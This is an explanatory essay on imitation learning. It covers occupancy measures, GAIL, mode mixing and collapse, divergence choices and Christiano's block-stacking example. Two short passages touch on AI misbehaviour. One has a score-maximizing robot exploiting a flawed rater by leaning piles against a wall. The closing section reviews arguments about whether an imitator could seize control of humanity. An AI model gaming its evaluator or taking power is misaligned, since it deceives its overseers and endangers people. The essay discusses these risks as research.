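The theorem that only one memoryless policy has a given occupancy measure applies only to the states the policy visits. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves that two memoryless policies with equal occupancy measures agree in every state they visit. They can differ in any way in states that neither reaches.

Syed and colleagues found a memoryless counterpart for mixture policies, but such counterparts exist much more generally. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that for every policy, no matter how much it remembers within an episode, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure. The result requires conditions that always hold when later steps are discounted.

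A group of demonstrators amounts to a mixture policy, and its counterpart is easy to derive. Let demonstrator $i$ contribute a share $w_i$ of the episodes, follow policy $\pi_i$, and visit state $s$ on average $d_i(s)$ times per episode, counted with the discount. Then the group visits $s$ on average $\sum_i w_i d_i(s)$ times and takes action $a$ there $\sum_i w_i d_i(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)$ times. Dividing the second number by the first gives

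$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_i\frac{w_i d_i(s)}{\sum_j w_j d_j(s)}\,\pi_i(a\mid s).$$

The fraction is the share of visits to $s$ that come from demonstrator $i$. At every step, the imitator behaves as if it picked a demonstrator at random again, with these shares as the probabilities, and took that person's action. If two drivers make equally many trips but one is on the highway three times as often, that driver's habits get three quarters of the weight there.

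To check that $\tilde\pi$ reproduces the group's frequencies, let $d(s)$ be the group's visits to $s$. Every visit either starts an episode or follows a step from some state, so

$$d(s)=I(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}d(s')\,\tilde\pi(a'\mid s')\,\mathcal{T}(s\mid s',a').$$

The imitator's own visits satisfy the same equations. These have only one solution when $\gamma<1$, so the two sets of visits are equal, and so are the frequencies of each action.

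### Two guards at a junction

Two guards patrol a building the same number of times. On each patrol, the guard passes the same junction four times and each time walks one of two loops of equal length. One guard always takes the left loop, and the other always takes the right. The state includes the guard's location but not which loops the guard has already walked.

Both guards reach the junction equally often, so the formula gives left and right a probability of one half each. The imitator averages 2 left turns and 2 right turns per patrol, the same as in the pooled recordings, and it visits every corridor as often as the guards. But it takes the same loop all four times with a probability of only $2\times(1/2)^4=1/8$. On the remaining 7/8 of patrols it mixes the loops, which neither guard ever did.

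| Left loops in one patrol | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Memoryless imitator | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |

Adding a clock to the state changes nothing, because half of the recorded guards still go left at each pass. Longer patrols make mixing more common. With ten passes, only 1 patrol in 512 stays on one loop. The problem also occurs when the split is uneven. If the left guard makes 9 of every 10 recorded patrols and each patrol has four passes, the imitator still mixes the loops on 34 percent of its patrols. It goes right at every pass on only 1 patrol in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10 in the recordings.

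The problem can arise with just one demonstrator if that demonstrator has a memory. Laroche and colleagues describe a policy that repeats one action a fixed number of times and then stops. Its memoryless counterpart stops after a random number of repetitions. For a guard who walks exactly four rounds and then goes home, their formula without a discount gives an imitator that chooses to walk a round rather than go home with probability 4/5 each time. The imitator walks exactly four rounds on about 8 percent of nights and goes home without walking any on 20 percent.

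Whether mixing the loops does harm depends on what the patrols are for. Suppose each loop has a pressure gauge, and an engineer needs four readings from the same gauge to spot a trend. The guards always take all four from one gauge, but the imitator does so on only 1 patrol in 8. If the patrols are meant to stop a burglar, mixing helps because it makes the next loop harder to predict.

Including the first turn in the state removes the mixing, because the junction then becomes three states. Before any turn, half of the recorded guards go left. After a first turn to the left, all of them go left, and after a first turn to the right, none do. The formula then gives an imitator that chooses its first turn at random, with equal odds, and repeats that choice, so it matches the guards' distribution over whole patrols.

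The same theorem applies to a larger state. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) describes a related version for policies that remember their choice of sub-policy, called an "option". In that version too, each occupancy measure that includes the option corresponds to one policy.

The imitator must remember its first turn, and training must include that memory in what it compares. If training compares only positions and turns, an imitator with memory does equally well whether it repeats its first turn or tosses a coin at every pass.

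### How generative adversarial imitation learning works

An engineer can count visits in a building with two loops, but a simulated humanoid has too many possible states, and most never occur in the recordings. Exact matching would then force the imitator to avoid every state-action pair missing from the recordings. Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL) instead penalizes differences between the occupancy measures and trains a classifier to estimate those differences.

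The classifier, or discriminator, takes a state and an action and returns a number $D(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the imitator. With $\pi_E$ for the demonstrators' policy, the full objective is

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\ln(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi).$$

The first two terms are high when the discriminator classifies well. The last term is an entropy bonus, where $H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[-\ln\pi(a\mid s)]$ measures how random the imitator's choices are and $\lambda\ge0$ sets the weight of the bonus.

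For a fixed imitator, the best discriminator maximizes $\rho_\pi\ln D+\rho_E\ln(1-D)$ for each pair separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)+\rho_E(s,a)}.$$

Substituting this into the objective gives, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence is a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, and it is zero only when the two measures are equal.

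Training alternates between the imitator and the discriminator. The imitator first acts in the simulator with its current policy, producing new state-action pairs. A gradient step then adjusts the discriminator to separate these pairs from the recorded ones a little better. Finally, a reinforcement learning step updates the policy to lower the expected total of $\ln D(s,a)$ over its actions. Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimization for this step, which limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies so that a noisy estimate can't change the policy too much.

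Suppose the imitator goes left at the junction three times in four. The best discriminator returns $0.75/(0.75+0.5)=0.6$ for a left turn and $0.25/(0.25+0.5)=1/3$ for a right turn. Their costs are $\ln 0.6\approx-0.51$ and $\ln(1/3)\approx-1.10$. Turning right has the lower cost, so the policy update makes it more frequent. Once the imitator goes left half the time, both turns have the same cost and the update no longer favors either one.

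The entropy bonus doesn't encourage the imitator to commit to one loop. If the imitator can remember its first turn, tossing a coin at each of the four passes has an entropy of $4\ln2\approx2.77$, while tossing one coin and keeping to the result has an entropy of $\ln2\approx0.69$. Both match the guards' frequencies, so any positive $\lambda$ favors the imitator that mixes the loops. In practice the bonus may matter little, since Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero on eight of their nine tasks. On the ninth, a reaching task, a value of 0.001 gave a small but statistically significant improvement with four recordings.

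In those experiments, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 percent of the demonstrator's performance on the harder simulated bodies. On the humanoid, it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data tested, while behavioral cloning never got above 60 percent. But the demonstrator on each task was a policy that Ho and Ermon had trained by reinforcement learning, so the recordings did not combine several people's habits.

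### Why single steps do not reveal a switch

At the junction, the discriminator receives only "junction, left" or "junction, right". The guards and the coin-tossing imitator produce each pair at the same rate, so the best possible discriminator returns one half for both pairs, and more data or a larger network can't improve on that.

The policy update looks ahead, since it takes into account the total cost of the rest of the episode. But that total is a sum of terms that each depend on one state and one action, so its average depends only on the occupancy measure, and two left turns cost the same as a left and a right.

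Now let the discriminator receive the whole patrol. Four left turns have probability 1/2 among the guards and 1/16 under the coin-tosser, so the best discriminator returns

$$\frac{1/16}{1/16+1/2}=\frac19.$$

It returns 1 for a patrol that mixes the loops, because no guard ever makes such a patrol. An imitator with a memory can lower its cost by committing to one loop. An imitator without a memory also has a reason to stop mixing. Under Ho and Ermon's version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, always going left is 0.43 from the guards' distribution over patrols, while the coin-tosser is 0.99 from it. But an imitator that always goes left never makes the right-hand guard's patrols, and a different divergence would weigh that omission differently.

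*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a discriminator of this kind, a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step and processes the full trajectory before scoring it. The imitator, also a recurrent network, gets its reward only at the last step because the discriminator's scores for unfinished trajectories are unreliable. This makes learning harder, since a single final score doesn't show which of the four turns spoiled the patrol.

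For the guards, a discriminator that receives each turn together with the previous one would be enough, because a guard's consecutive turns never differ. But the two turns may be hundreds of time steps apart, so a discriminator that receives only the last few time steps would miss the change.

Comparing whole episodes is also hard when recordings are scarce, a problem Ke and colleagues stress. Lazzati and Metelli prove that for some tasks with $S$ states and $T$ steps, even $(S-1)^{T-1}-1$ recordings leave an expected error of at least $1/(2e)$, about 0.18, in matching the distribution of total reward. They measure error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For 10 states and 10 steps, that is about 387 million recordings. Matching whole trajectories is at least as hard, because the trajectory determines the total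 reward. These are worst cases, though, and a handful of recordings would show that the guards make only two kinds of patrol.

### What the performance guarantees cover

Adversarial imitation remains attractive because it limits a different failure, compounding errors. A cloned policy that makes one small mistake can end up in a state that no demonstrator visited and make more mistakes there because it hasn't learned what to do.

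*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) works out how much this matters for a large family of imitation methods. A moment is the average value of some function of behavior, such as the number of collisions. Each method tries to match the demonstrators on a class of such functions, while an opponent looks for the function on which the imitator matches them worst. The classes differ in whether the functions describe the reward of a single step or a Q-value, the total reward expected after taking an action in a state. They also differ in whether the comparison uses the demonstrators' states or the imitator's.

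Let $T$ be the number of steps and $\epsilon$ the remaining mismatch per step, on a suitable scale. The bounds below omit constant factors and apply to the imitation gap, which is the demonstrator's expected total reward minus the imitator's.

| What the imitator matches | What training needs | Largest possible gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward moments, over its own episodes | Recordings and a simulator or the real environment | $\epsilon T$ | GAIL |
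| Q-value moments, on the demonstrators' states | Recordings only | $\epsilon T^2$ | Behavioral cloning |
| Q-value moments, on its own states | An environment and a demonstrator who answers questions | $\epsilon HT$ | DAgger |

In DAgger, the imitator acts, and a demonstrator then labels the states it reached with the right actions. The number $H$ is roughly how many steps the demonstrator would need to recover from a mistake.

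Swamy and colleagues use the example of a cliff to explain the difference between the first two rows. An imitator that steps over the edge on its first move loses 1 point per step for the rest of the episode. Cloning compares actions only on the demonstrators' states, where this mistake affects just the first step. With $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the imitator can therefore make the mistake with probability 0.1 and still have an average mismatch of 0.001, losing about 10 points per episode. When training compares whole episodes of the imitator's own behavior, the same mistake also shows up at every later step. To keep the same average mismatch, the imitator can make it only about once in 1,000 episodes, so it loses about 0.1 points per episode. Swamy and colleagues also give examples in which the gap grows as fast as the bound, so no cleverer algorithm can improve on these two rates.

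Comparing whole episodes gives a better guarantee but makes the optimization harder. In a task that branches like a tree, with 5 actions at each of 10 steps, an imitator that does this may have to search almost 10 million paths. Cloning treats each step separately, so it considers only 50 options.

All of these bounds concern expected reward, and the coin-tossing guard is perfect by that measure. Swamy and colleagues mention in a footnote that a mixture of policies "can then be collapsed to a single policy", citing Syed and colleagues. Collapsing the mixture of the two guards in this way turns one coin toss per patrol into four.

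Matching less of the demonstrator's behavior can sometimes work better. In a toy task, Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly through a forest from demonstrations that passed the trees on either side. DAgger tried to match the average action and crashed into the first tree, even though it had the demonstrator's corrections. DAeQuIL, another imitator, got through when given moments that measured whether it swerved, regardless of direction. But the designer must already know that direction doesn't matter, and occupancy matching was supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

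### When does matching need fewer recordings than cloning?

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies how the gap shrinks with the number of recordings $N$ in tasks with a finite number of states $S$. If the imitator doesn't know how actions change the state, cloning has an expected gap of at most about $ST^2/N$. No method can improve on this in the worst case, even if the imitator can question the demonstrator during training.

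Knowing the dynamics does help. Their algorithm MIMIC-MD copies the demonstrator's action wherever the recordings contain one. Elsewhere it chooses actions that bring its state frequencies close to the demonstrator's. The gap is then at most about

$$\min\left\{T\sqrt{S/N},\;ST^{3/2}/N\right\},$$

which for episodes of 100 steps improves on the bound for cloning by a factor of at least 10, apart from constants.

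*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that the factor $T^{3/2}$ is the best possible when there are three or more states, and that MIMIC-MD runs in a reasonable time. If the demonstrator is optimal for the true reward, there are only three states, and the reward comes at the end, another algorithm does better, with a gap that shrinks as $1/N$ however long the episode is.

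The 2021 paper summarizes an analysis by Xu and colleagues in which GAIL's gap grows more slowly than cloning's as the task gets longer, but shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$ instead of $1/N$. GAIL therefore has the advantage in long tasks with few recordings, but cloning may catch up when there are many.

The improvement from $T^2$ to $T^{3/2}$ holds for a deterministic demonstrator, who always does the same thing in the same state at the same time. Pooled recordings of two guards who turn in opposite directions at the same junction do not meet this condition. For demonstrators who vary, Rajaraman and colleagues' upper bound is no better when the dynamics are known, so these results do not establish an advantage for mixed demonstrators.

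Cloning and occupancy matching also give the same result for the guards. With unlimited recordings, a cloned policy that outputs probabilities learns that half of the turns at the junction go left, so it chooses left at random half the time, as GAIL does. Occupancy matching can keep an imitator from drifting away from the demonstrators' states, but it doesn't stop the imitator from switching from one demonstrator's behavior to another's.

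### Experiments with mixed demonstrators

There is less experimental work than theory on adversarial imitation from mixed recordings. Ke and colleagues' paper is about demonstrations with several modes, but for their simulated robots they had to use demonstrations with only one, because a reinforcement learning policy had generated the data.

Li, Song and Ermon (2017) tested this directly in *InfoGAIL*. An agent moved across a plane at constant speed and chose its direction at each step. The unlabeled demonstrations traced three different circle-like paths. The imitator received its last five positions and a random code, which took one of three values and stayed fixed throughout each episode. GAIL learned to draw circular paths, but its codes did not correspond to the three demonstrated paths. Behavioral cloning drifted off the paths. The paper shows these results as drawings, without error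 rates.

This test is informative because the code let GAIL commit to one circle for each value, but GAIL's objective gave no reward for using it. InfoGAIL adds such a reward and did separate the circles. The experiment is less informative about switching between circles midway, since five recent positions may already reveal which circle the agent is on.

In *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models*, Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues (2022) report numbers for harder tasks, though not for plain GAIL. They tested InfoGAIL and VAE-GAIL, another variant with a code for each episode, using demonstrators who walked in one of six directions or at one of several speeds. For each code, they measured the average reward over 100 episodes for the mode that code matched best.

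| Task | Demonstrator | InfoGAIL | VAE-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles in a plane | 998 | 766 | 912 |
| Four-legged "ant", six directions | 1,032 | −15 | −573 |
| Humanoid, six directions | 6,207 | 1,334 | 2,286 |
| Two-legged walker, several speeds | 1,965 | 947 | 1,184 |
| One-legged hopper, several speeds | 2,230 | 1,217 | 1,066 |

On a task where a robot arm reached for random points, VAE-GAIL hit 18.6 percent of its targets. These figures come from a paper promoting a competing method, and they reflect the best training iteration for every method, but the gaps are large. The paper's own combination of GAIL and cloning, which also fixes a code for each episode, scored 5,458 on the humanoid. Adversarial training can work with mixed demonstrators when something else in the method keeps their modes separate.

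Recent literature disagrees about how adversarial imitators fail. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), GAIL averages over different strategies and produces behavior that can't belong to any expert. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) instead describes mode collapse, in which the imitator settles on only a few trajectories that reliably fool the discriminator. Vahabpour and colleagues also expect GAIL to learn only some of the modes.

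Neither averaging nor collapse is optimal under GAIL's objective. With unlimited data, perfect training, and a policy that can represent any set of probabilities, an imitator of the two guards would flip a coin at every pass. Averaging is more likely when the policy can express only one bell curve of actions, as in Li and colleagues' driving experiments. Collapse is a training failure also seen in the image generators that inspired GAIL. The same imitator could have different problems on different tasks.

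Several newer systems for animated and robotic bodies give the discriminator more than a state and an action. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* lists three that give both the discriminator and the policy a label for the type of motion, so that any collapse stays within one type. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) describes a similar change in CALM, which reduced the mode collapse of its predecessor, ASE, by having the discriminator take a reference motion into account. For the guards, a label with the guard's name would serve the same purpose as a memory. The recordings never contain a right turn labeled with the left guard's name, so even a discriminator that receives one step at a time could detect it.

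Rewards and plotted paths do not distinguish these failures well. A low score on the humanoid task could mean that the imitator fell over, walked in only one of the six directions, or changed direction halfway. To measure how often adversarial imitators switch modes, an experimenter would have to label the mode at each step and count the changes within each episode.

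## What does the best available imitation look like when exact imitation is impossible?

The imitator of the two guards could match their patrols exactly once it had a memory, but many imitators have no such fix. A robot arm may be slower than a human hand, and a small language model cannot reproduce everything a larger one does. Training then moves the imitator toward the closest behavior it can produce, and which behavior is closest depends on how closeness is measured.

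### A robot that imitates best by failing

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a person stacking blocks for a robot to copy. The person succeeds in about 3 seconds in 95 percent of trials, and the pile collapses in the other 5 percent. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. Christiano argues that by many natural measures the best mimic fails every time, even though anyone who wanted a stack of blocks would have the robot work slowly.

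Let the robot fail with probability $q$ and succeed slowly otherwise.

| Outcome | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stack in 3 seconds | 0.95 | 0 |
| Stack in 10 seconds | 0 | $1-q$ |
| Collapse | 0.05 | $q$ |

The forward KL contains the term $0.95\ln(0.95/0)$, so it is infinite whatever the robot does and cannot rank the options. The reverse KL contains the term $(1-q)\ln((1-q)/0)$, which is infinite unless $q=1$, meaning the robot always fails. In that case the reverse KL is $\ln(1/0.05)=\ln 20$, or about 3.0.

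The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which adversarial imitation minimizes, compares each distribution with the average of the two. If the robot always fails, the average gives 0.475 to a fast stack and 0.525 to a collapse, and the divergence is

$$\tfrac12\Big[0.95\ln\tfrac{0.95}{0.475}+0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.525}+\ln\tfrac{1}{0.525}\Big]\approx0.59.$$

(This is the usual definition, half the quantity Ho and Ermon use.) A robot that always succeeds slowly never does anything the person does, so it gets the largest possible value, $\ln2\approx0.69$. Between these extremes, the slope is $\tfrac12\ln\frac{q}{q+0.05}$, which is always negative, so the more often the robot fails, the closer it gets to the person.

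Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\tfrac12\big[0.95+(1-q)+|q-0.05|\big].$$

This equals 0.95 for any $q$ of at least 0.05, so a robot that fails one time in twenty gets the same value as one that always fails.

| Measure | Never fails | Fails 5% of the time | Always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Reverse KL | infinite | infinite | 3.00 |
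| Jensen-Shannon | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Total variation | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Christiano's claim therefore holds for reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon but, as stated, not for forward KL. He also mentions the probability that the robot and the person do the same thing, which in independent trials is $0.05q$ and is highest when the robot always fails.

Forward KL doesn't favor failure when fast stacks are impossible, but only because it is then infinite whatever the robot does. Suppose instead that the robot can manage a fast stack by luck, at most once in 1,000 trials. The divergence is then 6.51 if it fails 5 percent of the time and 6.36 if it fails whenever it isn't lucky. Failing more lowers the divergence because the recordings contain collapses but no slow stacks. Behavioral cloning minimizes forward KL, so it would also teach this robot to fail.

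Christiano writes that the main attraction of copying people is that the system "never does anything you wouldn't do." The failing robot meets that standard, since the person sometimes fails in the same way, but a robot that stacked slowly would violate it because the person never does that. When exact matching is impossible, the behavior everyone wants can be one that no demonstrator ever showed.

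### One bell curve for two modes

An imitator can also fail to match its demonstrators because its policy has too simple a form. Suppose the drivers at the obstacle again split evenly between left (−1) and right (+1), and each group's steering follows a bell curve centered on its number with a standard deviation of 0.1. The imitator's policy is a single bell curve with adjustable center $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$.

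Minimizing the forward KL means maximizing the average log probability of the recorded actions, which is

$$-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)-\frac{m^2+1.01}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The best imitation has mean $m=0$ and variance $\sigma^2=1.01$, so the imitator steers toward the obstacle on average, but its steering varies widely. About half of its actions fall between −0.7 and 0.7, where the demonstrators practically never steer.

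Minimizing the reverse KL puts the curve on one mode instead.

| Imitator's bell curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, centered at 0 | 1.6 | 18.2 |
| Narrow, centered at −1 or +1 | 99.3 | 0.69 |

The last figure is $\ln 2$ again, and there is a general rule behind it. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that if the modes don't overlap and the imitator $Q$ stays within mode $j$, which makes up a share $w_j$ of the demonstrations $P$, then

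$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_j)-\ln w_j.$$

The first term measures how badly the imitator copies the mode it chooses, and the second is a penalty that is larger for rarer modes. If the imitator can copy every mode perfectly, choosing the most common one gives the lowest total. With a 60–40 split, the penalty is 0.51 for the more common mode and 0.92 for the other. The formula doesn't penalize the imitator for leaving out the other modes.

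The formula also explains the block-stacking example. Failing is a mode with a share of 0.05, and the robot can copy it perfectly, for a reverse KL of 3.0, but it can't copy fast stacking at all. The rare mode can also be the better imitation when the common one is possible to copy but harder. Choosing a mode with a share of 0.05 over one with a share of 0.95 adds $\ln 19\approx2.94$ to the reverse KL once per episode, while small copying errors add to it at every step. If copying the common mode adds 0.03 per step and the rare mode can be copied perfectly, the rare mode becomes the better imitation after 99 steps. In long tasks, then, minimizing the reverse KL over whole trajectories can select the mode that is easiest to copy, even if hardly any demonstrators use it.

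Reverse KL can also put the imitator in the middle. If the imitator's steering is so noisy that its bell curve can't have a standard deviation below about 0.8, the best center under reverse KL is 0, because centering the curve on either side would put too many actions far beyond the outer edge of that mode.

### The argument for reverse KL, and its tests

In 2019 two groups independently described most imitation methods as ways of minimizing some member of one family, the f-divergences:

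$$D_f(p,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[f(u)\big],\qquad u=p(x)/q(x),$$

where $f$ is a convex function. With demonstrators $p$ and imitator $q$, choosing $f(u)=u\ln u$ gives the forward KL, $-\ln u$ the reverse KL, and $\tfrac12|u-1|$ total variation. The adversarial procedure can minimize an estimate of most of these after a change to the classifier's objective.

Ke and colleagues placed DAgger in the family alongside behavioral cloning and GAIL, as a method that minimizes an upper bound on total variation. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) added adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which differs from GAIL mainly in the policy's reward. With the best possible classifier, the reward for a state-action pair is $\ln(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, and maximizing it minimizes the reverse KL between occupancy measures.

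Ke and colleagues argued that many tasks need only one of the demonstrated modes, so an imitator should minimize reverse KL and ignore the others. In their simplest test, the demonstrator picks actions $a$ and $b$ equally often and never picks $c$. The imitator must use one of three policies: always $a$, always $b$, or a policy M that picks $a$ and $b$ with probability $\epsilon$ each and $c$ otherwise. Minimizing reverse KL led to a single-action policy, while minimizing forward KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence led to M. Calculating the Jensen-Shannon divergence for these three policies shows that M is the better imitation by that measure whenever it picks $c$ less than half the time. If $c$ means hitting the obstacle, Jensen-Shannon divergence ranks a car that crashes on 49 percent of its drives above one that always passes safely on the left.

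The results were similar on a three-by-three grid where the demonstrator passed an undesirable center cell on either side. The reverse KL policy went around the center, and the other two went through it. Both tests are so small that Ke and colleagues could list every policy and calculate its exact divergence.

The evidence from simulated robots was much weaker, partly because the demonstrations had a single mode. Training also kept getting stuck, so Ke and colleagues mixed in the true reward, which an imitator wouldn't normally have, with a weight of 20 percent. Reverse KL scored higher than GAIL on three robots and similarly on three others. Ke and colleagues also noted that reverse KL is hard to estimate because it depends on a ratio of probabilities that can grow without limit, and learning that ratio from samples may take exponentially many of them.

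Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether the direction of KL matters. AIRL had beaten behavioral cloning by a wide margin, but it differs from cloning both in using reverse KL and in comparing the states the imitator visits as well as its actions. They built FAIRL, a variant of AIRL that still compares states but uses forward KL. These are the scores after training on four demonstrations, with each policy taking its most likely action.

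| Simulated body | Cloning | AIRL (reverse KL) | FAIRL (forward KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 |

FAIRL did about as well as AIRL or better, so the advantage over cloning came from comparing states. It remained unclear whether settling on one mode helps, because each demonstrator had only one way of moving. Ghasemipour and colleagues said that a proper test would need demonstrators that each move in several ways.

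A year later, Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, tried different divergences on the related problem of learning from observations without recorded actions. Minimizing these divergences through reinforcement learning was prone to numerical instability, and they had to reformulate the method to make it work. Textbooks now cover this family of divergences, and the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives GAIL and AIRL from it. But the original case for reverse KL still rests mainly on small examples.

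### What later work adds

Much of the newer evidence comes from distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another, usually larger, model. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that the choice of divergence matters little when the imitator starts close to the demonstrator and can match it, because forward and reverse KL push training in the same direction near a perfect match. They push in different directions when the imitator can't represent the demonstrator or starts far from it.

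For forward KL, Zucchet and Linderman prove how much extra randomness the imitator ends up with. If its last layer is of the kind that language models use, then after full training

$$\text{imitator's entropy}=\text{demonstrator's entropy}+\text{remaining forward KL},$$

averaged over contexts. Whatever the imitator fails to learn comes back as added randomness. The bell curve obeys the same equation. The two-mode demonstrator has an entropy of −0.19 (for continuous quantities it can be negative), the remaining divergence is 1.61, and the imitator's entropy is 1.42.

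Reverse KL has no such law. In a toy model with a vocabulary of 64 tokens, it made the imitator less random than the demonstrator until the task became too hard, either because there were too many contexts to learn or because the demonstrator's choices were too varied. Beyond that point the imitator became more random than the demonstrator, just as the noisy driver's imitator goes back to aiming at the middle. When the two divergences were combined, a small change in the mix could make the entropy at the end of training drop abruptly. In Zucchet and Linderman's experiments with real language models, reverse KL never raised the average entropy, so imitators that are more random than the demonstrator may be rare in practice under reverse KL. They also warn that bell curves are an imperfect guide to models that choose among discrete tokens.

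Behavioral cloning has a further weakness that can grow with the length of the task. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures closeness by the squared Hellinger distance, $\sum_x(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)})^2$, taken over whole sequences. If the imitator can represent the demonstrator, cloning that maximizes log probability gets close with enough data, however long the sequence. When the imitator can't, there are tasks where some available model lies within $\epsilon^2$ of the demonstrator, but cloning returns one at a distance of about $\epsilon^2H$ for sequences of $H$ steps. This distance grows with $H$ until it reaches a constant, where cloning may learn nothing useful even though a good model exists.

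Rohatgi and colleagues fix part of this problem by smoothing the objective, but they prove that no method that adds up a separate loss for each step can avoid the factor of $H$. A known estimator avoids it but requires too much computation to be practical.

Even that estimator would not help with the blocks. The squared Hellinger distance between robot and person is $2-2\sqrt{0.05q}$, which falls from 2 when the robot never fails ($q=0$) to 1.55 when it always fails ($q=1$). Better algorithms bring the imitator nearer to the available behavior that is closest to the person's, which here is to fail every time.

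*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that an imitator bound to make some mistakes has to act in its environment to learn which ones are serious. Some efficient methods start practice episodes from states in the demonstrations. That fails if the imitator can't reach those states by itself. A humanoid may learn to finish a backflip from halfway and still be unable to get halfway. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that it helps to include, among the starting states, ones that the best policy within the imitator's ability would visit, and their simulations support this. Less expert recordings, such as a robot's own clumsy attempts, can supply such states.

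### Judging the result instead of copying it

Christiano proposes having the robot maximize an objective. Designers could infer what outcome the person wants and have the robot pursue it, or a rater could score how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behavior. If a fast stack scores 1, a slow stack 0.9 and a collapse 0, the robot should stack slowly every time. Maximizing the objective also stops the robot from copying the person's mistakes.

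Inferring the outcome works only if the designers have already ruled out some goals. Suppose they want a policy that does well compared with the person under every reward in some set. If the set includes a reward given only for finishing in 3 seconds, every robot scores 0.95 below the person on it, and stacking slowly looks no better than failing. To exclude that reward, the designers have to decide that a slow stack is nearly as good as a fast one.

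A rater makes that decision directly but may be wrong, and a system that maximizes the score will exploit the errors. If the rater judges from a photograph and gives 0.95 to a pile that leans against a wall, a robot maximizing that score should lean every pile against the wall. Christiano calls maximization the only response we really understand, but he would like to avoid some of its problems by fixing direct imitation.

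A participant in a later forum discussion of the essay suggested another way to treat slow success as close to fast success, the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between outcomes. Suppose a slow stack is 1 unit from a fast one, and a collapse is 5 units from either. A robot that always fails is then 4.75 from the person, while one that stacks slowly and fails 5 percent of the time is only 0.95 away. The robot would therefore stack slowly rather than always fail, although it would still knock over one pile in twenty on purpose. This method also needs sensible distances between outcomes, and nobody has a good way to define them for written answers to questions.

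An imitator could also give up when it can't follow the demonstrator. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) develops such a method and extends it to imitators that lack the demonstrator's policy. The method's guarantee weakens as the best available policy becomes more likely to deviate from the demonstrator at some point in an episode. The analysis assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, so it doesn't cover a person who sometimes drops the blocks.

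The same discussion also covered whether capable models would still have the problem. The skeptic argued that if a person operates the robot by remote control, the recordings contain only movements the robot can make, and a large model should be able to learn those. Others replied that imitators also fall short because they have too little data or because training gets stuck, though such failures need not lead the robot to adopt the behavior that the person shows 5 percent of the time. Christiano said that he had mostly been thinking of a different demonstrator, a person who works with the help of AI systems. If engineers train a model to imitate this person, give the person that model as an assistant, and repeat, the demonstrator becomes more capable each round, and eventually the model will be too small to match the demonstrator.

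Making the imitator larger helps more when the demonstrator is a fixed human than when the demonstrator keeps improving. Distillation also deliberately creates a capability gap between the two by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, so the choice of divergence still matters for systems far more capable than the ones Christiano wrote about.

### Does good imitation rule out catastrophe?

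A robot that always drops its blocks does little harm. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) consider the worst case, in which an imitator takes control of humanity and causes or allows its extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained such control, and that very few who did would accept extinction. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell apart from any person, and a sufficiently advanced imitator will probably imitate people too well for that.

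Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter answer involve some part of the imitator pursuing goals of its own. David Krueger's objection is the closest to the problem of the blocks. He argues that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler description than "achieve it as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one and plan far better than people do. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever acted optimally, if that means seizing power just to be sure of success, so the recordings are evidence against the simpler description, and an imitator capable of taking over the world should be able to detect this.

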